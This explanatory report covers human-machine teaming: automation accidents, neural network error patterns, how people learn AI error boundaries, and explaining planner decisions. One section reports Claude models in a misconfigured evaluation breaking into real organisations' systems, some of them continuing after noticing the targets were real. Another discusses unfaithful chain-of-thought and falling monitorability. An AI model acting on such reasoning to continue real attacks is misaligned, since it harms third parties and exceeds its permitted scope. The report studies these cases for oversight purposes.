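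The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross there only after continually classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did in her case. The NTSB says the design did not account for jaywalkers, so Uber's engineers had in effect built in the assumption that people cross at crosswalks.

The sensors provided enough warning for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 243 feet from the point of collision, and even braking within Uber's own limits, it could have stopped in roughly 140 feet. But at that moment the software was predicting that a vehicle would continue in the next lane, which did not require braking.

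Uber's car registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second at that point, because the company feared that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. Nothing alerted the operator when the wait began. When the wait ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

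Uber relied on the operator to step in before this point. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she kept her phone, from 6 seconds to about 1 second before impact. The NTSB gives her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. It also faults Uber for failing to guard against complacency in people who supervise automation.

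An attentive operator would still have known little about what the software was doing. Her tablet displayed the route and the car's movement, and the NTSB mentions no display of how the software was classifying objects. Uber also expected operators to intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. She would have had to see the pedestrian herself and guess whether the car had allowed for her. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but those trips could show little about how the car would treat a person walking a bicycle across the road unless some of them had included one.

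### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots supervise automation much more closely than the operator in Tempe did, but two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft still crashed. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. This can cause a stall, in which the wing loses lift. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

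Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore repeatedly pushed the nose down, although the aircraft was not about to stall. The pilots could tell that the nose kept dropping, and they also had to deal with conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a stall warning. But Boeing's pilot manuals did not describe MCAS, and the alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft.

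MCAS lacked the evidence that its sensor was wrong, and the pilots did not know that software was acting on that sensor. Both were trying to keep the aircraft flying. The 2016 Defense Science Board study attributes many automation accidents of the 1990s to a different problem, in which the crew and the flight computer had different goals. For example, the crew might be continuing an approach to land while the computer was trying to climb away for another attempt. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares the two sensors.

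A crew could survive the fault without understanding it. On the aircraft's previous flight, different pilots had the same problem, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail stabiliser, and flew on to Jakarta. They didn't record in the aircraft's log that they had switched off the motor, so the next crew had less information than they could have had.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, found that Boeing had also assumed pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure and all the alerts that would come with it.

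After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told airlines how pilots should respond to such a fault. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew of Flight 302 did switch off the motor, but then could not adjust the stabiliser by hand. Even pilots who know that a machine is acting on a false assumption may not have the time or the means to correct it.

### AI agents in misconfigured evaluations

A machine can also get a false assumption from the people it works for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of how well the company's Claude models can attack computer systems. Each test sets up a fictional scenario in which a model has to find secret information on another machine. The prompt told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding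 between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew the models had access. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which a model broke into real systems, which belonged to three organisations.

According to Anthropic, the models at first took the real systems to be part of the exercise. That was understandable, since such tests often include realistic details, and a realistic target was therefore weak evidence that anything was wrong. The models differed in what they did with stronger evidence:

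- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if this was the real internet. It then talked itself out of the idea, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the setting was staged. It never revisited this conclusion, and its actions affected 15 real systems.
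- An internal research model noticed that the system it had entered had no connection to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The date that misled Mythos 5 was correct. A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain point, so it may classify a later year as an error.

The prompt's effect is comparable to that of the starting probability in the aircraft example. If a model started with a 1-in-1,000 chance that its targets were real, evidence 50 times more likely to appear if they were real would raise this to only about 5%. Yet even a 5% chance of attacking a real company is a good reason to stop and ask. Anthropic likewise says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment.

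This is Anthropic's account of its own models, and it relies partly on their written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced their decisions. The company also has an interest in concluding that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. At the time of the report, it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, but Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

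The people in charge misunderstood the situation for longer than the models did. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it searched its records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Until then, only the models had encountered evidence that the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. With a list of permitted targets, the models could also have checked whether a target was allowed without having to tell a real company from an invented one.

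## How neural networks reach an answer, and why people misjudge where they fail

In the accidents described so far, people and machines mostly had different information. But giving them the same information wouldn't make them fail on the same cases. An operator and a neural network might each label 80% of a thousand photographs correctly and still get mostly different ones wrong. If the operator doesn't have time to check every answer, she checks the photographs that look difficult to her, and these may not be the ones the network gets wrong.

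### From pixels to a label

A network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record each pixel's brightness. The network's first layer takes a small patch of the grid, multiplies each number in it by a weight, and adds up the results. With some sets of weights, for example, the sum is large if the patch contains a vertical edge and close to zero if it doesn't. The layer repeats this across the whole image with many different sets of weights, and replaces negative sums with zero.

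The next layer does the same with the first layer's output, so it can respond to combinations of edges, such as corners or stripes. After many layers, the network has turned the photograph into a list of numbers called features, each of which measures how strongly some pattern is present. It then calculates a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight for that class and adding up the results. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. For a network that only distinguishes trucks from cars, the formula is:

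probability of truck = e^(truck score) / (e^(truck score) + e^(car score))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The bigger the gap between the two scores, the closer the probability is to 100% or 0%.

Engineers set the weights by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. They start with random weights and feed the network photographs that people have labelled. After each batch, a training program nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the correct labels more probable.

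This process never requires a reason of the kind a person would give. A soldier who identifies a truck can point to its cargo bed and explain what a cargo bed is for. The network has only a very long calculation, and reading it does little to explain the answer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, point out that researchers know every parameter of such a network and can inspect every pixel of its training data, yet still struggle to understand its behaviour.

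### The dirt road shortcut

Suppose engineers train the truck-and-car network on photographs in which nearly all the trucks are on dirt roads and nearly all the cars are on tarmac. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it learns only three features, which respond to a boxy outline, windows and the texture of dirt. Real networks have far more features, and few are so easy to name. After training, the truck score is 1.5 × outline + 1.5 × dirt, and the car score is 0.5 × outline + 2 × windows.

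| Photograph | Outline | Windows | Dirt | Truck score | Car score | Probability of truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck on a dirt road | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 95% |
| Truck on tarmac | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Car on a dirt road | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 80% |
| Empty dirt road | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0 | 99% |

The network does well on trucks on dirt roads, so it will score highly if the engineers test it on more photographs from the same collection. But it can't recognize a truck on tarmac, and it labels a car on a dirt road as a truck. This is called shortcut learning. The network has learned a rule that works on its training data because it relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Training didn't discourage the rule because dirt was a good sign of a truck in those photographs.

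The empty road gets the highest probability in the table, although there is no vehicle in the photograph. One cause is that the formula only compares trucks with cars, and the two probabilities have to add up to 100%, so neither probability can show that both are absent. The other is that the truck score keeps rising with the amount of dirt, so a photograph with more dirt than any in the training data can get a more extreme score than a real truck. Unless engineers add a separate check for unfamiliar input, the operator will see 99% and no warning. The network's confidence may even be well calibrated on the test photographs, because none of them was an empty road.

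A less obvious shortcut is to recognize objects by their texture. Earlier researchers tested networks on unnatural images and found that many are biased towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues applied the texture of one object to the shape of another, so a picture might have the outline of a car and the surface of a dog's fur. A person who goes by the outline will answer "car" and a network that goes by the fur will answer "dog", even if they agree on every ordinary photograph of cars and dogs.

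### Measuring whether two observers fail on the same items

Geirhos and colleagues measured error consistency to tell whether people and networks solve a task in the same way. Error consistency is whether two observers succeed and fail on the same items more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because two observers can both be right 80% of the time for different reasons.

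The overlap between two observers is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the overlap to expect by chance is:

expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the observed overlap with this figure:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

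A κ of 0 means the overlap is no more than chance, and a κ of 1 means both observers fail on exactly the same items. Suppose an operator and a network are each right on 80 of 100 photographs. By chance they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, an overlap of 0.68. If they are actually both wrong on 10, they are both right on 70, so the observed overlap is 0.80 and κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

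The study tested sixteen standard image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Ten people saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. On the pictures that set texture against shape, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made errors that were more human-like on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or the texture-shape pictures.

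If an operator and a network were each right on 80% of photographs and κ were 0.07, the network would be wrong on about 26% of the photographs she gets wrong and 19% of the ones she gets right. How hard she found a photograph would therefore be almost no help in deciding whether to check the network's answer. If her adviser were instead a second person, also right 80% of the time, and κ were 0.33, those figures would be 46% and 13%, so it would make sense to double-check the advice on photographs she found difficult. However, the network would be right on about three-quarters of the photographs she gets wrong, and the second person on only about half.

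Pairs of networks agreed with each other far more than pairs of people did. The highest agreement (κ = 0.793) was between two networks from different design families, so a commander who bought both to get a second opinion would have received much the same answers from each.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that the low consistency between people and networks comes at least partly from differences in accuracy. In the silhouette experiment, for example, people were right on 75% of the silhouettes and the networks on 54%, so the overlap expected by chance was 0.52. Even if a network had failed on every silhouette that people failed on, it would also have failed on another 21% that people got right, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.79, and κ could not have exceeded about 0.56. The paper also suggests that the high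 agreement between networks was due to biases in the step that turns features into labels. On a different dataset, it found a κ of about 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between monkeys.

Error consistency (κ) also misses some differences. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) notes that it measures only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the observer gave. If a person mistakes a boat for a barge and a network mistakes it for a bear, κ treats the two errors as the same, but an operator would find the network's error much stranger. A high κ also doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way, since different methods can fail on the same items.

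### Making the features more human

The 2020 networks are now old, and researchers have since tried to bring machines' features closer to human ones. One way is to ask people which of three pictures is the odd one out, and adjust the network so that it gives similar features to pictures people consider similar. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues try to do this at several levels of abstraction. People can tell two breeds of dog apart, but they also group all dogs together and separate animals from vehicles. A network may capture some of these distinctions and miss others.

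This approach could help operators if it led to failures they could predict, but human-like features don't guarantee that. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did better than any earlier network on a benchmark that includes how well a network's activity predicts that of real neurons. Yet Geirhos and colleagues found that its κ with people was only 0.066, while its κ with the ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.711. The truck-and-car network could similarly learn very human-like features for trucks and still give dirt too much weight in the final score. A direct test would have operators predict which photographs a network will get wrong, before and after engineers make its features more human.

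A network that made all the same mistakes as its operator couldn't catch any of them, so it might be better to aim for errors she can predict, whether or not she would make them herself.

### When a machine fails at something easy

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites Madhavan and colleagues' finding that a machine's failures on easy tasks harm operators' trust and reliance more than its failures on difficult ones. In their first experiment, participants looked for targets with an automated aid that missed only easy targets for some of them and only difficult targets for others. Those who saw the easy misses trusted the aid less on the difficult trials, disagreed with it more, and did worse overall. In a second experiment, false alarms had much the same effect as misses.

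Part of the explanation may be that people readily notice errors on easy tasks. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of brain activity and trust in automated agents, suggests that these errors stand out because the operator could easily have done the task herself.

The participants' inference would have been sensible about a human colleague, since a student who can't add 7 and 5 will not do well at calculus. Applied to a machine, the same inference can lead operators to ignore advice when they need it most. Suppose an aid catches 70% of easy targets and 90% of difficult ones, while the operator catches 95% and 50% on her own. She should trust herself on the easy targets and the aid on the difficult ones. But she can see the aid miss easy targets, and she can't tell how well it does on targets she can't find herself. If she concludes that it is bad at finding targets and ignores it,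 she will catch 50% of the difficult ones instead of 90%.

A recent experiment with generative AI did not find this effect on reliance. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them $0.50. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Their best strategy was therefore to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

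Participants who had seen one error bid $0.27 on average, compared with $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. The difficulty of the diagrams the AI got wrong made little difference to bids, which averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could be due to chance. Yet in a questionnaire, participants' expectations of the AI's performance fell significantly more after errors on easy diagrams than on hard ones. Trust and reliance seem to have diverged here, as they often do.

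The bids also suggest poor resolution. They fell by 12 percentage points, from 54% of the reward ($0.27) to 42% ($0.21), while the success rate that participants had watched fell by 40 points, from 90% to 50%. This comparison is rough because some people dislike gambling even at good odds. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the tool in the bidding phase, so a low bid may reflect doubts about their own skill.

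Anthis and colleagues propose that what matters is how clearly people can see the pattern in a machine's errors. People know what a calculator can and can't do, even though it is nothing like a person. In their experiment, both patterns were easy to spot because the diagrams appeared in rough order of difficulty and participants saw a summary of the results. An operator who sees a machine's errors one at a time, over months and among hundreds of other tasks, doesn't have this advantage. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors.

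### Learning a machine's error boundary

An operator can discover that a network fails on tarmac without knowing how the network works. A machine's error boundary is the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people can learn this boundary from experience in *Beyond Accuracy*.

In one experiment, workers on an online marketplace played a game in which they inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI system named Marvin. Accepting Marvin's advice earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 cents if it was wrong. They could also press a button to have the answer computed for them, which earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time on objects of that kind. A random rule determined which objects were defective, so workers couldn't use their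 own expertise and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

On average, workers came closer to the best possible decisions as they played. In one game, the error boundary was about as simple as possible, with Marvin wrong on every small circle and right on everything else. Even so, one worker lost money each time she guessed the boundary wrong. She first learned to reject small red circles, then made mistakes on small blue ones and learned to reject those too. She made one more mistake on a red one before working out, after about 45 rounds, that colour didn't matter.

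Other versions of the game were harder. Workers earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules instead of one, for example if it failed on red squares and on small circles. They also generally earned less when each object had more features to consider. They could cope with a rule that held only most of the time, as long as Marvin was never wrong outside it. But if Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to half.

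That last result may exaggerate the difficulty. Marvin was right on 85% of the objects outside the rule, so accepting its advice there would have earned an average of only 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and workers had little to gain by trusting it. Other features of the study may have made people look better than they are. Each version had only 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter as likely spam, which would also have removed honest workers who never understood the pattern. Workers also found out after every round whether they had been right, whereas an operator watching a hillside may never learn who was there.

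Bansal and colleagues describe a further problem that arises when the person and the machine don't have access to the same features. Cases that differ for the machine may look identical to the person, who then can't understand why it sometimes fails. Teams with different sensors face this problem. Suppose an infrared camera mistakes warm rocks for people. Its error boundary is sharp in terms of temperature, but its errors look random to an operator who can't see temperature, and the game suggests that people learn very little from errors of this kind. Showing her the temperature of the ground might improve her trust calibration more than another month of practice.

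They recommend that developers consider all this when choosing between models. A slightly less accurate machine can make for a better team if its errors follow a simple rule. Suppose one machine is right 92% of the time and fails unpredictably, and another is right 90% of the time but fails only on small circles. An operator who can identify small circles herself would do better with the second machine once she has learned when it fails.

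### What people infer from one good answer

A language model can do so many things that nobody can learn its whole error boundary by trial and error, so people have to generalise from the few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how it had answered another and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

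Participants did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers looked for pairs that did affect people's beliefs. They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise an estimate. The model predicted that wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's minds (46% compared with 32%).

Some of people's inferences were reasonable but wrong. In one case, participants saw that Llama-2, a language model from Meta, had correctly answered where a footballer would be playing after several players swapped positions. They became more confident that it could do the same for a teammate in an almost identical question, but it answered that one incorrectly. In another case, the model correctly answered a question about consumer spending but failed at basic arithmetic.

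Vafa and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how a more capable model can do worse in practice because users misjudge where it fails. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users soon learn the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic questions. If they give it 100, it gets none wrong. Users of the second model see it solve a multivariable problem and assume it can do all the simpler mathematics too. If they give it 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets all 100 single-variable questions wrong.

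The researchers tested this on eight real models. They scored each model on how well people's expectations matched its answers, giving credit when people were confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. But it had the worst, 0.379, when wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for medical advice. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

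The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the change in rank suggests. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score is close to the average doubt people would have about wrong answers. On this measure GPT-4 scored about 38% and the best model, Alpaca, about 39%. A gap of one point, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, may well be chance. The comparison also relied on beliefs that the small language model estimated from a single earlier answer. The scores do suggest that people would be about 60% confident in wrong answers from any of the eight models, which is a serious problem for high-stakes work even if GPT-4 is no worse than the others.

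These models are now several generations old, and people may have become better at predicting language models with use. Still, related experiments support the general finding. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to the model's own. It also describes work by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people judged how difficult tasks were for a language model by how difficult they are for humans, although the two did not match.

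### Can operators rely on a model's written reasoning?

Many newer language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. An operator can read the steps and judge them as she would a colleague's, but she can rely on them to predict the model's behavior only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what actually led to the answer. Training that rewards correct answers doesn't necessarily make the steps faithful, because a model can reach an answer by a shortcut and still generate a plausible argument for it.

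Researchers can test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the note probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the note. Suppose the note changes 100 answers and the written reasoning mentions it in 40 of them. In the other 60, a reader would find an ordinary argument for C and could not tell that a different note would have produced a different answer.

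Such a rate depends partly on the researchers' judgement, because they decide what counts as a mention. "I see a note, but let me check this myself" could count either way. *Measuring faithfulness depends on how you measure* (2026) addresses this problem. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of faithfulness in reasoning models, published its prompts and annotations, which helps others check these decisions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) deals with a different gap, between the text a model generates while it is thinking and the answer it then gives the user. An operator who sees only the answer may miss something in the earlier text.

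METR, which evaluates AI systems, argued in a 2025 post titled *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* that unfaithful reasoning can still be useful. If a task is too long for a model to do without writing down intermediate results, those results must appear in the text, where an operator can check them. In Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that its plan might be a real attack. Anyone reading at the time would have had good reason to stop the run, whether or not the rest of the reasoning was faithful.

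This safeguard may be getting weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for its new model GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is how well observers can tell from a model's written reasoning what it is doing.

Written reasoning is better for helping an operator find problems than for ruling them out. A false statement or an alarming plan in the text is important information. But she learns less from reasoning that looks sensible than she would if a colleague had said the same thing, because the model's next answer may not follow the principle stated in the text. Bansal and colleagues also note that inspecting an explanation can take as long as doing the task itself, and an operator with six screens will not read a chain of thought for each one.

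## Why a plan chosen by optimisation can look wrong to the people beside it

Engineers write down the formula an optimising machine uses to choose a plan, and anyone with enough time can check the arithmetic, whereas nobody writes down the rule a neural network uses to recognise a truck. The Defense Science Board's worry about unfamiliar reasoning still applies to optimisation, because a plan can be the correct answer to the formula and look absurd to the officer who has to carry it out. This sometimes happens because the officer has the facts wrong, and sometimes because the formula leaves out something that matters.

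### How a planner picks a route

Suppose a helicopter has to take supplies to an outpost, and a program plans its route. The program has a world model, which describes the possible routes, how long each one takes and how likely the helicopter is to come under fire. It may also have constraints, which are conditions that every acceptable route must meet, such as landing with 20 minutes of fuel left. Its objective function is the formula whose value it tries to make as low as possible (in other programs, as high as possible). Here the formula is:

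cost = minutes of flight + 10 × percentage points of risk

Suppose a planner scores each route by adding 10 minutes to its travel time for every percentage point of risk. Route A takes 40 minutes at 2% risk, so it scores 60. Route B takes 55 minutes at 1% risk, so it scores 65. The planner picks A because its score is lower.

The 10 in the formula is a value judgement. It means whoever set it would accept ten more minutes in the air to reduce the risk by one percentage point. B is one point less risky than A but takes 15 minutes longer, so B is the better choice for anyone who would accept more than 15 minutes per point. A constraint allows no such trade-off. If the rules required a risk below 2%, the planner would reject A even if it saved three hours.

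The choice can also depend on very small differences. If A's risk rose from 2% to 2.6%, A would cost 66 and the planner would switch to B. An operator who dismisses so small a change as noise might conclude that the program is erratic, although it applied the same formula both times.

Instead of optimising, people often take the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An officer might accept any route that takes under an hour with no more than 2% risk. She looks at B first because she flew it last week, finds that it qualifies, and stops looking. Had she started with A, she would have chosen A. She and the planner can therefore choose different routes even if they use the same facts and priorities.

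### An old map and a missing village

Now suppose the officer does compare the routes using the planner's own formula, but her threat map is out of date and puts A's risk at 4%. She expects the planner to pick B. Once she has the current figure, she agrees with the planner. But if A also passes low over a village, she may consider something the planner's formula leaves out, and count the danger and disturbance to the people there as equal to ten extra minutes.

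| Whose calculation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40 + 20 = 60 | 55 + 10 = 65 | A |
| Officer with the old map | 40 + 40 = 80 | 65 | B |
| Officer with the current map | 40 + 20 = 60 | 65 | A |
| Officer with the current map, counting the village | 40 + 20 + 10 = 70 | 65 | B |

She would be wrong to overrule the planner in the case of the old map, but she is right to do so in the case of the village, where no further information about threats should change her mind. The two refusals look the same from outside, so a commander who counted overrides might attribute both to distrust of automation.

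One way to tell them apart is to compare the two totals item by item. If the officer and the planner have different figures for the same item, one of them has bad data. If she has an item that the planner lacks, the objective function may be incomplete. Their past agreement on routes with no village nearby would not have revealed that gap. If the items and figures match but the weights differ, the disagreement is about priorities, which is for the commander to settle.

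Machines that learn by trial and error also have an objective, usually called a reward, and they can score highly by using methods that people have ruled out. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held simulated dogfights as part of its Air Combat Evolution programme. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds. It relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which American pilots' training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide.

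A pilot could reasonably call that tactic reckless, since a collision in a simulator kills nobody. He could also see it as a good tactic that people avoid only because they are in the cockpit. The 5–0 score doesn't show which view is right, and the program also had its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate from its sensors. In 2023 the programme tested learned software in a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board, against an F-16 flown by a person. A collision in those tests could have killed people, however the software's reward scored it.

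### Finding the smallest correction

When the officer's map is the problem, somebody has to correct it. But a planner's world model may contain thousands of facts, and she has no time to go through them all. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose an algorithm for finding the few that matter. They object that earlier planners explained their plans only in terms of their own models, which is little help to a person who has a different one. Their algorithm treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the person's model, and looks for the smallest set that makes the machine's plan the best one in that model too:

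1. List every point on which the person's model differs from the machine's.
2. Check whether the machine's plan is already the best plan in the person's model. If it is, no explanation is needed.
3. If it isn't, try each correction alone, then each combination of two, and so on.
4. Stop at the first combination that makes the machine's plan the best, and give the person those corrections.

One example is a warehouse-style robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive across the room and put the block down, so the tucking looks like a waste of time. The plan makes sense once the person learns one fact, that the robot can't move until it has tucked in its arm.

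The officer could be wrong on several points at once. Suppose she thinks A has a 4% risk and takes 48 minutes, and B takes 60 minutes. Her figures give A a score of 88 and B a score of 70, where lower is better. Correcting either flight time alone still leaves B with the lower score. Correcting A's risk alone lowers A's score to 68, so the shortest explanation is that A's risk is 2%.

An explanation this short can fail when she learns more. If she later learns that B takes only 55 minutes, she will put B's cost at 65 and A's at 68, and the planner's choice will look wrong again. She might even suspect that the first explanation was a trick, although everything she has learned is true. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind of explanation, called monotonic, which no later correction can overturn. Here it consists of A's risk and flight time. A's cost is then 60, which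 is lower than B's whichever time she assumes for B.

In their tests, the shortest explanations were often much shorter than the full list of differences. When two models of a block-stacking problem differed on ten points, two or three corrections were enough, but a delivery problem with five differences needed four or all five. The search also took much longer as the number of differences grew. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten, which is too long for a helicopter crew to wait.

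No people took part in these tests. The researchers made each "human" model by deleting random parts of the planner's model, but real people's errors have causes, such as an old map, and may occur together. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that there may be several equally short explanations, and that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory.

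The method also makes three strong assumptions. The first is that the machine already has the person's model, in the same format as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the machine would normally have to learn this model. In practice, the planner would need some way to detect that the officer was using yesterday's map.

It also assumes that the person can find the best plan in her model as well as the machine can. Giving the satisficing officer every correct figure might not change her choice, because B still takes under an hour and has an acceptable risk.

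Finally, every correction moves the person's model towards the machine's, so the method works well only if the machine's model is better on the points where they differ. In the village example, the smallest correction that makes A the best route in the officer's model is to reduce the cost of the village to zero. If she accepted it, she would agree with the planner, but her model would be worse. The researchers allow for the person to reject an explanation and negotiate a change to the machine's model instead, but their algorithm doesn't search for such changes.

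*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that suits the village example better. A person asks why the planner didn't do something else, and the method turns her question into an extra constraint on the problem. If the officer asked why the helicopter couldn't avoid the village, the planner would solve the problem again with A excluded and return B, at a cost of 65 instead of 60. She would then only have to decide whether avoiding the village is worth more than the extra 5, without saying exactly how much it matters to her.

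### Plans that match expectations, and plans that reveal themselves

The planner could also avoid the argument by choosing B, which the officer expects. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, separate three properties that researchers had often confused. A plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is predictable if its first steps leave little doubt about the rest. It is legible if it reveals which of several possible goals the machine is pursuing.

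A plan can be explicable without being predictable, and vice versa. If two equally good routes lead round a hill, the officer will find either one explicable, but she can't predict which one the helicopter will take until it turns. Conversely, a robot might take a detour because its arm sticks out and could hit a wall. An observer who doesn't know about the arm would find the detour inexplicable, but after the first step she might be able to predict the rest.

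Legibility matters when she doesn't know the goal. Suppose the helicopter could be going to the outpost or to a fuel depot, and she thinks each equally likely. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes legible behaviour as behaviour that raises the probability an observer gives to the true goal. If the helicopter turns east early on 80% of its trips to the outpost but only 10% of its trips to the depot, an early turn east should make her 89% sure that it is going to the outpost. If it flew north for the first ten minutes of every trip, she would still think the two destinations equally likely during that time.

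Making a plan explicable can make it worse. If the planner chose B to match what an officer with an old map expects, it would add 15 minutes to the flight for one point less risk, a bad trade by its own formula. The officer would also still have the old map, and might use it for her next decision. Predictability and legibility constrain the planner less, because an officer can prepare for a route that she wouldn't have chosen and notice early if the helicopter leaves it. However, she can't tell from either property whether the route is a good one.

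A crew may need to recognise a machine's goal quickly. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever. This put the aircraft into a mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage it, but the mode stayed on, and the crew then switched on the autopilot.

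The first officer pushed the control column forward to continue down to the runway. In go-around mode this did not disconnect the autopilot, which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose up. These opposing inputs largely offset each other for a time, so the aircraft's path gave little sign of how far the stabiliser had moved. After the engines went to high thrust and the captain took over, the nose rose steeply and the aircraft stalled. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

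An autopilot in this mode steers towards a goal, though it doesn't search through plans as the route planner does. Here its goal was the opposite of the crew's. Unlike the 737 MAX accidents, this one did not begin with a faulty sensor. The captain knew that go-around mode had come on. The crew needed a clear indication of what the autopilot was doing in that mode, or for it to stop when they pushed against it.

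### Experiments with an automated scheduler

Experiments at MIT give some idea of how people treat an optimiser's plans under time pressure. Participants supervised a simulated team of unmanned vehicles that searched for hidden targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles divided tasks by auction. Each bid the amount by which a task would improve the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. The planner regularly prompted participants to consider a new schedule, which they could accept, change or ignore.

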